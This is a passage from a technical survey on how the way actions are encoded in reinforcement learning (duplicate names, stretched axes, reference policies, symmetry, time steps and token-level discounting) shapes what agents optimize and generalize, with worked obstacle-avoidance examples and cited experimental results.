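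The same bias affects generative flow networks, which are trained to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. Deleu and colleagues show that several methods for training them are equivalent to entropy-regularized learning with a corrected reward. In *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024), three equivalent ways of attaching a node to a graph make the flow toward the resulting graph three times too large, just as three names triple the weight of passing on the right.

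In *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2025) trained a network to connect six nodes into a graph. Each of the 112 possible shapes earned a reward of 1. Without a correction, the network produced each shape in proportion to the number of distinct ways to number its nodes. It estimated the total reward at 26,706 instead of 112, because it was in effect counting the 26,704 numbered graphs.

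In molecule design, the direction of the bias depends on the encoding. Kim and colleagues show that a network that adds one atom at a time makes too few symmetric molecules, while one that joins ready-made fragments uses too many symmetric fragments. In 5,000 molecules built from fragments, the uncorrected network used cyclohexane, a symmetric ring of six carbon atoms, 5,220 times, compared with 1,042 times for the corrected network. Both networks had the same reward, so the preference for cyclohexane came largely from how actions were counted.

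### Stretching a continuous axis

A steering number has no list of names to count, but stretching its axis has a similar effect. If p(a) is the probability density of a continuous action, its *differential entropy* is:

h(a) = −∫ p(a) ln p(a) da

Now describe the same action with a new number b = f(a). Where the axis stretches, the density falls by the stretch factor |f′(a)|, which gives:

h(b) = h(a) + E[ln |f′(a)|]

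Suppose every number from −1 to 0 means passing on the left, every number from 0 to 1 means passing on the right, and all earn the same reward. The best policy under the bonus spreads its choices evenly over the axis, so it goes left half the time. If an engineer makes the right-hand side three times as long, the numbers run from −1 to 3, and the best policy goes right three times out of four. The old half-and-half split would now earn a bonus of 1.24α, up from 0.69α, but spreading evenly over the new axis earns 1.39α.

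Stretching the whole axis uniformly, for instance by writing steering as a percentage, adds the same constant to every policy's entropy. This doesn't affect a decision considered on its own, but it can affect behavior over many decisions, because an agent that receives the constant at every step may gain by prolonging the task. Whether it does depends on the algorithm. Wen, Liao and colleagues (2024) note in *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* that the entropy term in PPO covers only the current step, whereas soft actor-critic includes entropy in the long-run objective.

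In one common design, the network draws a number from a bell curve, and a function called tanh squeezes it unevenly into the range the motor accepts. An engineer can calculate the entropy bonus before or after the squeeze. If it is calculated before, the bonus depends only on the curve's width, so it favours wide curves wherever they are centred. Calculating it afterwards also favours curves centred away from the limits of the range, because tanh packs numbers together there.

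*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two bonuses with each other and with no bonus, using three training runs per condition, on a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles and a simulated dog that had to stand. "Near a limit" means within 5% of the range from either end, and "return" is the total reward in an episode.

| Where entropy is measured | Legs: commands near a limit | Legs: return | Dog: commands near a limit | Dog: return |
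|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the squeeze | 71.4% | 13,829 | 45.6% | 470.5 |
| Nowhere (no bonus) | 29.8% | 16,011 | 23.6% | 464.1 |
| After the squeeze | 18.8% | 15,539 | 5.3% | 594.4 |

The two bodies had the same ranking of near-limit figures but different rankings of returns. Random sampling doesn't explain the difference in movement. With sampling switched off, the dog trained on entropy before the squeeze still jumped between opposite limits 2.27 times a second, compared with 0.01 times for the dog trained on entropy after the squeeze. This is good evidence that the encoding of the bonus shapes the learned policy, although the difference is in how the bodies move, not in which outcomes they favour. He and colleagues also found that a direct penalty on commands far from the middle kept the dog away from the limits about as well, so an engineer who wants moderate commands doesn't need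 an entropy bonus.

### Measuring randomness against a reference

The effect of duplicate names disappears if randomness is measured against a suitable reference policy π₀. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The KL divergence KL(π‖π₀) is 0 when the two policies match and grows as they differ more. The agent now maximizes Σ π(a) Q(a) − β KL(π‖π₀), where β is the weight of the penalty. The same derivation as before gives an optimal policy proportional to π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this result as the original policy "tilted" by the reward.

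Suppose the reference gives each side a probability of 1/2, so each of the three names for right gets 1/6. Their combined weight is 3 × 1/6 × exp(Q/β) = 1/2 × exp(Q/β), the same as if right had a single name. The probability of left therefore returns to 1/2. Stretching an axis lowers the policy's density and the reference's density by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, show that this also works when an option is split into variants of different value. They model an agent that can't examine every option. It draws candidates from the reference and is more likely to accept a candidate the more valuable it is. Suppose option x has variants y, and the reference divides the probability of x among them as π₀(y|x). In the notation used here, the value of the whole option is:

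U(x) = β ln Σ π₀(y|x) exp(U(x, y)/β)

The chance of choosing x depends on its weight, π₀(x) exp(U(x)/β). If we substitute the formula for U(x), the exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves Σ π₀(x, y) exp(U(x, y)/β), the summed weight of the variants. The agent therefore chooses x equally often whether the list shows x as one option or shows all its variants. It also inspects the same number of candidates on average.

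This result holds only if the undivided option has the value the formula gives. Suppose "right" covers three equally likely lanes worth 1, 1 and 0, and β is 1. Then "right" must be worth 0.76, which is above the lanes' average of 0.67 but below the best lane's 1. If an engineer gives "right" the value of the best lane instead, the short and long lists lead to different behaviour.

### Who chooses the reference

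The KL penalty removes the effect of the list only if the reference doesn't itself depend on the list. With a reference that is uniform over n names, the penalty equals ln n − H(π), so subtracting it is again the same as adding an entropy bonus, apart from a constant. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this equivalence as a lemma, and Wen and colleagues describe soft actor-critic as the case with a uniform reference. To avoid this dependence on the list, someone has to decide which names mean the same thing and how much probability each group should get. For the obstacle, an engineer could give each side half, which seems natural, give equal shares to all steering angles, or copy how often human drivers choose each side. Each choice would lead to a different optimal policy.

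If the reference gives an action a probability of 0, the optimal policy does too, whatever the action's reward. A very narrow reference can also make training unstable, even if it gives no action a probability of 0. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) kept a reference policy's average action fixed and reduced the spread around it. As the spread approached zero, the KL penalty and the size of the updates exploded.

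For a language model, Wen and colleagues use the obvious reference, the model before reward training. It gives nonsense tokens very little probability, which avoids the main problem with a uniform reference. But it also passes on the original model's tendencies, good and bad. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested the penalty on a small language model. On a task called PantryPlan, the original model scored 0.91 for solution diversity, and the model trained with a strong penalty scored 0.93. The trained model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 79.7% for a rival method that rehearses solutions found during training. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty limited the model to 20.7%, while the rival method reached 81.6%.

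A pretrained model also assigns probability to wordings, not directly to outcomes. Suppose it writes a command to pass on the left with probability 0.2, and all its commands to pass on the right add up to 0.05. If both sides earn the same reward, the optimal policy after training still goes left four times as often, as if going left earned an extra reward of β ln 4. That preference comes from the text the model learned from and may have nothing to do with driving. Duplicate commands are also not guaranteed to share a fixed total probability. If an engineer adds a second tool for passing on the right, the pretrained model may give it some of the probability it previously gave to passing on the left, and the number of names for an action then affects how often the trained policy chooses it.

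## The view that encoding steers what an agent generalizes

An agent can't try every action in every situation, so it has to estimate the value of untried actions from its experience with others. The training reward doesn't determine how it should do this. On the third view, the action encoding helps determine it, so two agents with the same reward and experience but different encodings can end up preferring different actions. This is easy to prove for value estimates in small examples. There is less evidence about dispositions, because most of the experiments again measure only performance.

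### How learning about one action changes the estimates of others

If an agent keeps its value estimates in a table, trying "right" changes the entry for "right" and no other. A neural network uses many of the same weights for all its estimates, so a change that corrects one estimate also moves others. Suppose the agent tries action a, and its estimate Q(a) turns out to be too low by δ. One small learning step then changes the estimate for another action b by roughly:

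ΔQ(b) ≈ α δ ∇Q(a) · ∇Q(b)

α is again the learning rate, and ∇Q(a) is the gradient, a list of how strongly Q(a) changes with each weight. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Success with a raises the estimate for b if the sum is positive and lowers it if the sum is negative.

The encoding matters here because the network calculates its estimates from the numbers that represent the actions. Take the smallest possible network for the robot at the obstacle, with a single weight w that starts at 0:

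Q(a) = w·a

The gradient is a, so on the signed scale the gradients for left (−1) and right (+1) multiply to −1. If the robot tries only "right" and earns 1 each time, w rises to 1. The robot then rates left at −1, although it has never gone left, and straight at 0, so it ranks driving into the obstacle above passing it on the left. With interchangeable labels, each action has its own weight, so the product of the gradients is 0 and trying "right" leaves the other two estimates unchanged.

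The signed scale still fails when the robot tries all three actions. Suppose a crash now returns −1, so the true returns are 1 for left and right and −1 for straight. Even with a constant added, so that Q(a) = w·a + c, the three estimates must lie on a straight line. The line with the smallest squared error has w = 0, because left and right are equally good, and c = (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The robot therefore estimates a return of 1/3 for every action, including going straight and crashing. With a separate label for each action, it learns the true returns exactly.

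| Actions tried | Encoding | Left | Right | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right only | Signed scale, Q = w·a | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right only | Labels | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | Signed scale, Q = w·a + c | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three | Labels | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The signed scale works better where opposite actions have opposite values. For example, a cart can balance a pole by pushing toward the side on which the pole leans. Let s be +1 when the pole leans right and −1 when it leans left, and let Q(s, a) = w·s·a. Once the cart has learned that pushing right works when the pole leans right, w is 1. The cart then correctly rates pushing left at 1 when the pole leans left, and at −1 when it leans right. A learner with a separate label for each combination has to learn all four values by trial. The signed scale assumes that reversing an action reverses its value, which is true for the pole but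 false for the obstacle.

### When the average of two good actions is a bad one

A policy that outputs a single steering number has a related problem. If engineers train it to copy demonstrations by minimizing the squared difference between its output and the demonstrated number, the output with the smallest error is the average. When a share p of the demonstrators pass on the right (+1) and the rest on the left (−1), that average is 2p − 1. Although every demonstration was safe, the robot hits the obstacle unless more than three quarters of the demonstrators chose the same side, because under the earlier rule any number between −0.5 and 0.5 means straight.

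An agent that learns from reward can escape this more easily. If it steers slightly to the right of centre, its random variations clear the obstacle more often on the right than on the left, so learning pushes it further right. At exactly 0, the pulls to the left and right cancel, but chance differences between samples soon break the tie and determine which side it ends up favouring.

In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the averaging problem in a simulated walking robot that sees only a 3-metre square around itself. The robot learned from about 10,000 routes from a planner that could see the whole map. Their method first calculates which gaps between obstacles are open, then picks one, and then outputs a direction and a distance. They compared it with methods that output the movement directly.

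| Method | Success, familiar numbers of obstacles | Success, new numbers of obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to one movement | 42.8% | 20.0% |
| Diffusion, which can represent several movements | 42.7% | 18.7% |
| Regression, with the list of gaps as extra input | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Pick a gap, then a movement | 70.4% | 62.0% |
| The same, also trained to head toward the gap | 96.5% | 95.2% |

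The third and fourth rows show that telling the network where the gaps were did not help, but making it choose one did. In the last row, an extra training target raised the success rate a good deal further, so the choice accounts for only part of the final rate. The diffusion policy failed in a different way from regression. It made 3.38 abrupt changes of direction per 100 steps on the familiar maps, compared with 0.25 for the full method, which suggests that it kept switching between routes. Peng and colleagues say that averaging and switching fit these numbers, but caution that they haven't traced each collision to one or the other. Each gap comes with 22 numbers that describe its position and the obstacles beside it, so the robot can recognize a similar gap on a new map.

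Another remedy is to change what counts as an action. *Distributions as Actions* (He, Mahmood and White, 2026) has the agent output probabilities over the labels, which makes the action space continuous for any list of labels. The midpoint between "always left" and "always right" is then a coin toss between the two, which earns 1 at the obstacle, whereas the midpoint on the steering axis earns −1. The value of a set of probabilities is p(left) + p(right) − p(straight), so even a linear estimator would be exact in this example. However, the agent has to learn values for a continuum of probabilities, which the paper describes as a new challenge. The remedy also depends on the type of distribution. If the agent outputs the centre of a bell curve over steering numbers, the midpoint between −1 and +1 still steers it towards the obstacle.

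### Generalization between labels

The labels in the small example shared no weights, but in a deep network they do. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes the situation as input and has one output per label, and these outputs share every layer except the last. Zhou, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Action-Generalization Gap in Deep Q-Learning*, measured how much such a network generalizes from one label to another. They compared it with an "oracle", a version of the same learner that knows in advance which actions are alike. After trying action a, the oracle updates every action b:

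Q_new(s, b) = Q_old(s, b) + α K(a, b) [ r + γV(s′) − Q_old(s, b) ]

K(a, b) is 1 if actions a and b differ only in name and 0 if they are unrelated. The *action-generalization gap* is the difference in learning performance between the oracle and the ordinary network.

With five copies of every action, the ordinary network took at most twice as long as the oracle to learn three simple control tasks. Without any generalization it should have taken about five times as long, so it had partly generalized across the copies. It generalized less well as the number of copies grew. On a pendulum swing-up task, the network matched the oracle when there were five copies of each action but clearly lagged behind when there were 15. With 50 copies it also settled at a worse final score, while the oracle did as well as with the original actions. On most of six Atari games, the gap was large both with five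 copies and with the full set of 18 joystick actions. Kanervisto and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear average difference between the full and minimal sets on Atari, so the effect may depend on the game or the learning algorithm.

Most of these results concern speed, so they fit the first view as well as the third. A more telling result comes from Zhou and colleagues, who added actions that each had a random effect and had the oracle treat them all as alike. On two of the three tasks, the oracle then did worse than the ordinary network. The researchers suspect that the random actions often had opposite effects, so treating them as alike corrupted the estimates for the normal actions too. Similarly, the linear critic at the obstacle goes wrong because its built-in rule about how actions relate is false.

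### Learning which actions are alike

An agent can also learn which actions are similar. *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that uses two networks. The first takes the state before and after an action and compresses the change into a few numbers, and the second predicts from those numbers which action the agent took. Training both networks to make this prediction correctly requires no reward, and it tends to give actions with similar effects similar numbers. The policy then outputs a set of these numbers, which the second network converts into an action. When an action earns a reward, the policy also becomes more likely to choose actions with similar numbers.

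Chandak and colleagues prove that some policy of this form is optimal if the compressed numbers contain everything needed to identify the action and each point stands for a single action. They add that some optimal policies may not have this form. This is consistent with both the first view and the third. An agent using the representation can still achieve the best score, but when several policies tie for it, the representation can influence which one the agent learns.

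They report large improvements on two recommendation problems with thousands of options. But Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Grid* that the method barely learned in a set of simulated mazes, with a median best score of about 0 where the strongest methods scored above 9.5. Actions with similar effects can also have different values. At the obstacle, an action mainly changes the robot's sideways position, so a representation learned from effects could easily recreate the signed scale, with the crash halfway between the two good actions.

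A learned representation can also cover actions that the agent has never used. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who makes a salad with unfamiliar tools, notices that one has a thin edge, and uses it to cut. Their agent first summarizes recordings of what each action does, such as a tool striking objects or a sequence of moves in an empty grid. The policy then scores each available action based on that action's summary and the current situation. At test time, the agent has to use actions that were absent from training, with recordings of each but no further training.

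Jain and colleagues found that ordinary training made the policy depend too heavily on particular training actions. A policy that favours a few actions gathers most of its data about those few. To counter this, they offered a random subset of the actions in each episode and added an entropy bonus. The bonus changes the objective, as discussed under the second view, but here its purpose is to improve generalization. With this encoding, the agent's learned preferences attach to properties such as sharpness and can carry over to an unfamiliar blade. An agent that knows its tools only as numbers has no basis for choosing the new one. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to agents whose list of actions changes from task to task.

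### Shuffling the controls after training

The proof that renaming preserves the optimal policy concerns the decision problem and doesn't cover an agent that has already learned one set of names. Hoppe and colleagues demonstrate the difference with agents in mazes. To move, an agent chooses four times from a short list of actuators. Each actuator pushes it in a fixed direction, and the pushes add up. The agent earns 10 for reaching the target and loses 0.05 per step, so a score near −5 means it never arrived. They trained agents with the actuators listed in order of direction, then changed the list without retraining. The scores are medians over ten training runs for their own method (DGRL) and an older one (DNC).

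| Change after training | DGRL | DNC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.58 | 9.57 |
| Two more actuators | 8.28 | −4.45 |
| Four more actuators | −4.48 | −4.95 |
| Actuators shuffled | −4.95 | −4.95 |

Shuffling the actuators made both DGRL and DNC fail. A third method also failed, but it had never reached the target before the shuffle either. When the list was in random order from the start of training, DGRL and DNC both scored 9.50. In a much larger maze, a random order from the start lowered DGRL's score only slightly, from 9.63 to 9.29, but cut DNC's best median score from 9.69 to 5.59. DNC searches for good actions among those with neighbouring numbers, which helps only if those actions have similar effects.

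These tests show that the agents tied what they had learned to how the actuators were numbered, but they are weak evidence of what the agents were trying to reach. A driver whose steering wheel suddenly works backwards will also miss the destination, despite still wanting to get there. To find out whether a preference survives, an experimenter would have to let the agent relearn the controls and then offer it a choice of targets.

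### Building in left and right

Engineers can also tell the agent outright that left and right mirror each other. Let f(s) be the mirror image of a situation and g(a) the mirror image of an action. A policy is mirror-symmetric if:

π(f(s)) = g(π(s))

On a signed scale, g just flips the sign, but with labels, someone has to specify that it swaps 0 and 1 and leaves 2 the same.

The agent can sometimes learn for itself which pairs of situation and action mirror each other. Mahajan and Tulabandhula (2017), in *Symmetry Learning for Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, treated two pairs as mirror images if similar sequences of rewards tended to follow them. They then trained a deep Q-network with an added penalty proportional to the squared difference between its estimates for the two pairs. Across six versions of a grid world, the ordinary network needed between 136 and 275 episodes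 to learn the best policy, while the network with the penalty needed between 31 and 54. On the pole-balancing task, the penalty raised the average score from 103 to 263 with one choice of settings, and by similar amounts with the others.

Symmetry also helps in situations not seen in training. In *Addressing imperfect symmetry*, Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk in eight directions. When the ant practised all eight directions, a standard algorithm reached a return of 892, and three versions with a symmetry term reached between 2,082 and 2,183. When it practised only two directions but was tested on all eight, the standard algorithm reached 824 and the symmetric versions between 2,040 and 2,580. This is some of the clearest evidence for the third view, because the assumption about mirrored actions determined what the ant did in directions it had never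 practised.

The obstacle shows how symmetry can hurt. If the obstacle is straight ahead on an otherwise empty road, the situation is its own mirror image. A symmetric policy that always gives the same output must then go straight ahead, because that is the only action that is its own mirror image. A symmetric policy that chooses at random can still pass, half the time on each side. Abreu and colleagues call such situations "neutral states". They describe a two-legged robot that can't take its first step because nothing favors either foot, so it can only jump with both. Their method avoids this by switching off the symmetry term near neutral states.

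Symmetry also reduces reward when the world is asymmetric in a way the agent can't observe. Suppose there is a ditch on the left that the robot's sensors miss, so the true returns are −1 for left, 1 for right and −1 for straight. A symmetric critic has to give left and right the same value, and the best fit is 0 for both. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between them earns 0 on average, although it could earn 1 by always going right. If the sensors detect the ditch, the critic only has to give left the same value as right in the mirror-image situation, where the ditch is on the right, so symmetry loses nothing.

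Abreu and colleagues tested this by making some of the ant's motors stronger than others. The two methods with a fixed mirror rule performed somewhat worse. A third method adjusted the rule during training, learning for instance how much harder one leg had to push to match another. When the motors differed by constant factors, this third method matched its return with equally strong motors.

### A reward known only up to its sign

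Symmetry can also prevent an agent from telling good outcomes from bad ones. In *interaction-grounded learning*, the agent never sees a reward and has to infer it from feedback, such as a brain signal or a gesture. "Values" here means these inferred rewards. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who imagines a number while a program displays guesses. The person's brain signal depends both on whether the guess is right and on which number is on the screen, so the feedback contains information about the action as well as the reward.

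Their method trains two functions for each action. One, f, predicts the hidden reward from the situation, and the other, ψ, decodes it from the feedback. Training makes the two agree on real data and disagree on data in which situations and feedback have been randomly re-paired. This comes down to minimizing a quantity proportional to:

−(f₁ − f₀)(ψ₁ − ψ₀)

The subscripts mark the average output when the hidden reward is 1 and when it is 0. If both functions swap good and bad, both brackets change sign and the product stays the same. More data can't help, because every world has an opposite with identical feedback and every reward reversed.

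Suppose one of the robot's three routes is open each time, and a passenger smiles when the robot takes the open route and frowns when it takes a blocked one. A robot that knows nothing about faces can learn which situations and routes lead to which expression, but not which expression means approval. If it guesses wrong, it will learn to choose blocked routes.

Xie and colleagues break the tie by assuming that, for each action, the agent knows a baseline policy whose success rate with that action is clearly above or clearly below one half, and knows which. A robot that picks routes at random succeeds only a third of the time, so the more common expression must be the disapproving one. The method fits each action separately, so with ten actions it must settle ten signs. An earlier method can use a single decoder for all actions because it assumes that feedback depends only on the reward, but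 it fails when feedback also depends on the action.

### Larger networks and more data

Extra capacity lets a network fit the experience it has, but the encoding still influences its estimates for actions the agent hasn't tried. Sceptics of the third view can object that a line with one or two weights is a poor stand-in for a modern network, and a richer network does fix part of the problem. Adding a squared term to the linear critic, so that Q(a) = c + w·a + v·a², lets it fit the three returns at the obstacle exactly, with c = −1, w = 0 and v = 2. But suppose the robot has tried only "right", and all three weights start at 0. Ordinary gradient descent raises each weight to 1/3, so the critic no longer rates left below straight, which leads to a crash, but it rates both at 1/3.

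Richer policies can also represent both ways around an obstacle, but within limits. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a policy turns random noise into actions, as diffusion policies do, a smooth map from noise to actions can't give much probability to many well-separated options. On the steering axis, a continuous map that sometimes outputs −1 and sometimes +1 must also pass through 0. Suppose the robot draws a number from a standard bell curve, multiplies it by a factor and limits the result to between −1 and +1. It steers into the obstacle 38% of the time with a factor of 1, and about 4% of the time with a factor of 10. Training can make the map steeper, but methods that keep a network smooth work against this.

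How much this matters depends on the task. Datres and colleagues found that standard simulated robot benchmarks contain few situations with several distinct good actions, and that plain regression remains competitive on them. In an obstacle-avoidance task in *Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy* (2026), a model with a single fixed output failed in 7.0% of trials because it averaged different movements, while models that could represent several movements failed this way in at most 2.5%. In the navigation tests, by contrast, regression collided in more than half of all trials. Peng and colleagues accept that the diffusion policy might separate the routes better with many more demonstrations.

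*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (Karim and Chlon, 2026) directly tests the appeal to more data. Karim and Chlon trained small networks to predict how a scene would change after a robot's commands. The commands were written either as absolute joint positions or as changes from the current position, the same choice that Feng and colleagues studied. Anyone who knows the current position can convert one form exactly into the other. A network trained on absolute positions picked the command sequence that led to a given outcome from 32 candidates 53.1% of the time. With the same commands written as changes, the rate was 15.4%, compared with 3.1% for guessing. The network predicts consequences, not values, but an agent that plans with it would choose different actions depending on how the commands are written.

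Raising the number of training examples from 150 to 1,200 widened the gap. The network improved only on the notation it had seen, so the ratio between its errors on the two notations grew from 2.5 to 9.9. Larger networks and longer training made the two sets of predictions agree even less, although Karim and Chlon discount that result because those networks were overfitting.

More varied data did help. When trained on both notations, the network chose correctly 44.3% of the time with absolute positions and 40.1% with changes, losing some accuracy on the first but gaining a lot on the second. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) reports a similar result in a maze with two versions of the same room, one of which doubled the effect of every action and halved the permitted range. An agent trained in both learned to represent matching positions in nearly the same way.

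Mixed training doesn't always work, even with only two notations. Karim and Chlon found that a network trained on both still made conflicting predictions for some commands in a block-pushing robot task when the same command was written in each notation. After two steps of prediction, the lowest cosine similarity between the two predictions was −0.348, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Adding a penalty for disagreement raised that figure only to 0.139.

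## Does the size of one action change what is optimized? Time steps, tokens, turns and plans

An engineer who wants a robot to get past an obstacle can let it choose a new steering angle a hundred times a second, write a command one token at a time, or commit to a complete path. Dividing the same behaviour into more actions can change which behaviour scores best, as the second view predicts, because many training methods do something once per action, such as discounting the reward or averaging over the actions in a response. The reward alone seems to favour the first view, on which the size of an action affects only learning, since the robot earns the same reward if it drives the same way.

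### Time steps

Most physical tasks run in continuous time, and an engineer decides how often the agent acts. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) showed that Q-learning breaks down as the time steps get shorter. This happens even though shorter steps don't limit what the agent can do. An agent that acts 50 times a second can do anything that one acting 10 times a second can, by repeating each action five times.

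Let δ be the length of a step in seconds, γ the discount factor per second and r(s, a) the reward per second. The agent takes action a for one step and then returns to its policy:

Q(s, a) ≈ δ r(s, a) + γ^δ V(s′)

During a short step, the state can't move far. If F(s, a) is the rate at which action a changes the state, then s′ is roughly s + δF(s, a). As long as V is smooth, V(s′) is roughly V(s) + δ∇V(s)·F(s, a), where ∇V(s) measures how V changes with the state. The factor γ^δ is roughly 1 + δ ln γ. Leaving out terms in δ² gives:

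Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δ[ r(s, a) + ∇V(s)·F(s, a) + V(s) ln γ ]

The action appears only inside the brackets, and δ multiplies everything in them. As δ approaches 0, Q(s, a) approaches V(s) for every action, so in the limit Q contains no information about which action is better.

Suppose that steering the wrong way for a full second lowers the robot's total reward by 0.5. One wrong decision then lowers it by about 0.05 at 10 decisions a second, about 0.01 at 50, and about 0.0005 at 1,000. A network whose value estimates are typically off by 0.02 can usually rank the actions at 10 decisions a second but not at 50. The best action is the same in every case, and an agent with exact estimates would still find it. The collapse in these differences therefore makes learning harder without changing the goal.

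To repair this, Tallec and colleagues have the agent learn V and a rescaled advantage separately:

A(s, a) = [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ] / δ

Dividing by δ cancels the shrinkage. In the example, the two steering directions differ by about 0.5 in A whether the robot decides 10 or 1,000 times a second. The network also has to give an advantage of 0 to the action the current policy would choose, because otherwise it could move an arbitrary amount from V to A without changing Q.

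Learning rates and exploration need adjusting too. Tallec and colleagues prove that the learning rates in their method must shrink in proportion to δ. If they shrink more slowly, the network's weights can grow without limit in an arbitrarily short time, and if they shrink faster, the weights stay where they started. Exploration needs adjusting because a robot that picks left or right at random every thousandth of a second drives straight on, as its turns cancel out. The repaired method uses random noise that drifts slowly, so the robot keeps going in one direction long enough to see the effect.

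Tallec and colleagues compared the repaired method with DDPG, a standard relative of Q-learning for numerical actions, on five simulated control tasks, running each condition five times. The repaired method performed reasonably at all step lengths on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". With shorter steps, DDPG got worse on the ant and on a running robot called Half-Cheetah, and its results on the pendulum became more variable. The repaired method was not clearly robust on Half-Cheetah either. That robot can settle into walking on its head or back, which may create jumps in the value function, and the theorem assumes there are none. On the fifth task, balancing a pole on a cart, the results were too noisy to interpret.

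In these tests, both methods used a discount factor adjusted to the step length. Without this adjustment, changing the step length changes the objective. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 per step, and the robot can choose between a reward of 0.3 after one second and a reward of 1 after five seconds. At 10 decisions a second, the small reward is worth 0.3 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.27, and the large one 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61, so the robot should wait. At 50 decisions a second, the same rewards are worth 0.18 and 0.08, so the robot should take the small one. Raising the discount factor to about 0.998 per step restores the original preference.

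### Discounting inside a command

Tallec and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever value comes from many small actions. A language model's response can contain thousands of tokens, but many of them have more than a small effect. For example, replacing "left" with "right" changes one token and reverses the manoeuvre. For tokens, the collapse of Q is therefore less of a concern than the discount.

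Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, compared two ways of calculating values for a model that acts by writing commands. The action-level method treats the command a as a unit:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The token-level method treats each token as an action. A command of n tokens earns nothing until its last token, and the learner discounts once per token. Write γ_w for the discount inside a command and γ for the discount between commands:

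Q(s, w₁…w_j) = γ_w max Q(s, w₁…w_{j+1}) if j is less than n

Q(s, w₁…w_n) = R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, w′₁)

Here w₁…w_j are the first j tokens of the command, and w′₁ is the first token of the next command. Applying the first line n − 1 times shows that the learner multiplies a command's value by γ_w^(n−1) before it reaches the first token, where the agent often chooses between commands. The next command's value shrinks in the same way, according to that command's length.

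Suppose a one-token command earns 1.00, a ten-token command earns 1.05, and the episode ends after either. The action-level learner chooses the long command. With γ_w = 0.99, the token-level learner assigns the first token of the long command a value of 0.99⁹ × 1.05, or about 0.96, so it chooses the short one. It would choose the long command only if that command had five tokens or fewer. The short command is the best choice under the token-level objective, so choosing it is not a failure of learning.

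The discount can also create a preference between actions that earn the same reward. In the obstacle example, the typed command for passing on the left has one token and the command for passing on the right has six, but both earn a reward of 1. The token-level learner values them at 1 and 0.95, so it prefers passing on the left because that command is shorter.

Discounting at each token also softens penalties. If a command receives a reward of −1, the value at its first token is −1 when the command is one token long, but −0.28 when it is 128 tokens long. Under this objective, an agent that expects to fail does better by writing a longer command.

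Wen and colleagues correct this by setting γ_w to 1 and discounting only between commands. The first token then gets the value of the best command that starts with it:

Q(s, w₁) = max over w₂ of max over w₃ … of Q(s, w₁…w_n)

Choosing the best token at each position therefore leads to the best whole command, and the command's length no longer matters. An earlier method from Wen and colleagues applies the same rule to entropy-regularized training. The correction keeps the practical advantage of working with tokens, because a learner with a vocabulary of V tokens builds an n-token command through n choices among V options instead of one choice among Vⁿ possible commands.

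They tested the correction with a language model of 7 billion parameters in a simulated kitchen and a simulated household, running each condition three times. The model usually chose from about ten commands, each five to ten tokens long. The corrected learner ended up at least as good as an action-level learner and learned faster, while the uncorrected token-level learner did worse. When they lowered γ_w in steps from 0.95 to 0.5 on a cooking task, the uncorrected learner fell further behind, as the formula predicts. The gap was also larger in a programming task where one action could contain up to 128 tokens.

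Setting both discounts to 1 also makes the number of tokens irrelevant, but it performed much worse than a discount of 0.95 between commands. A likely reason is that these tasks gave a single reward at the end, so an undiscounted agent gained nothing by finishing sooner.

Wen and colleagues also gave the trained agents six new household tasks, such as heating a pizza instead of a pancake. The corrected agent had the highest return in five of them, but all three trained agents completed every task within 50 steps in all 100 attempts, and returns differed only because some finished faster. The discount changed the value estimates and how well the agents learned, but nothing in these tests suggests that it gave them different goals.

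### Long names and low starting probabilities

Even before training starts, a language model tends to give long commands lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies a command's probability by a number below 1. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a three-token command would have a probability of 0.125 and a five-token command 0.031. In *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the command "pick up the tomato" starts at a disadvantage to "serve the dish" because it has more tokens, even when the robot has no dish to serve yet.

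TWOSOME has a language model score every available command and then turns the scores into a policy. A command's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer commands tend to score lower. To remove this disadvantage, TWOSOME can divide the logarithm of a command's probability by its number of tokens, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

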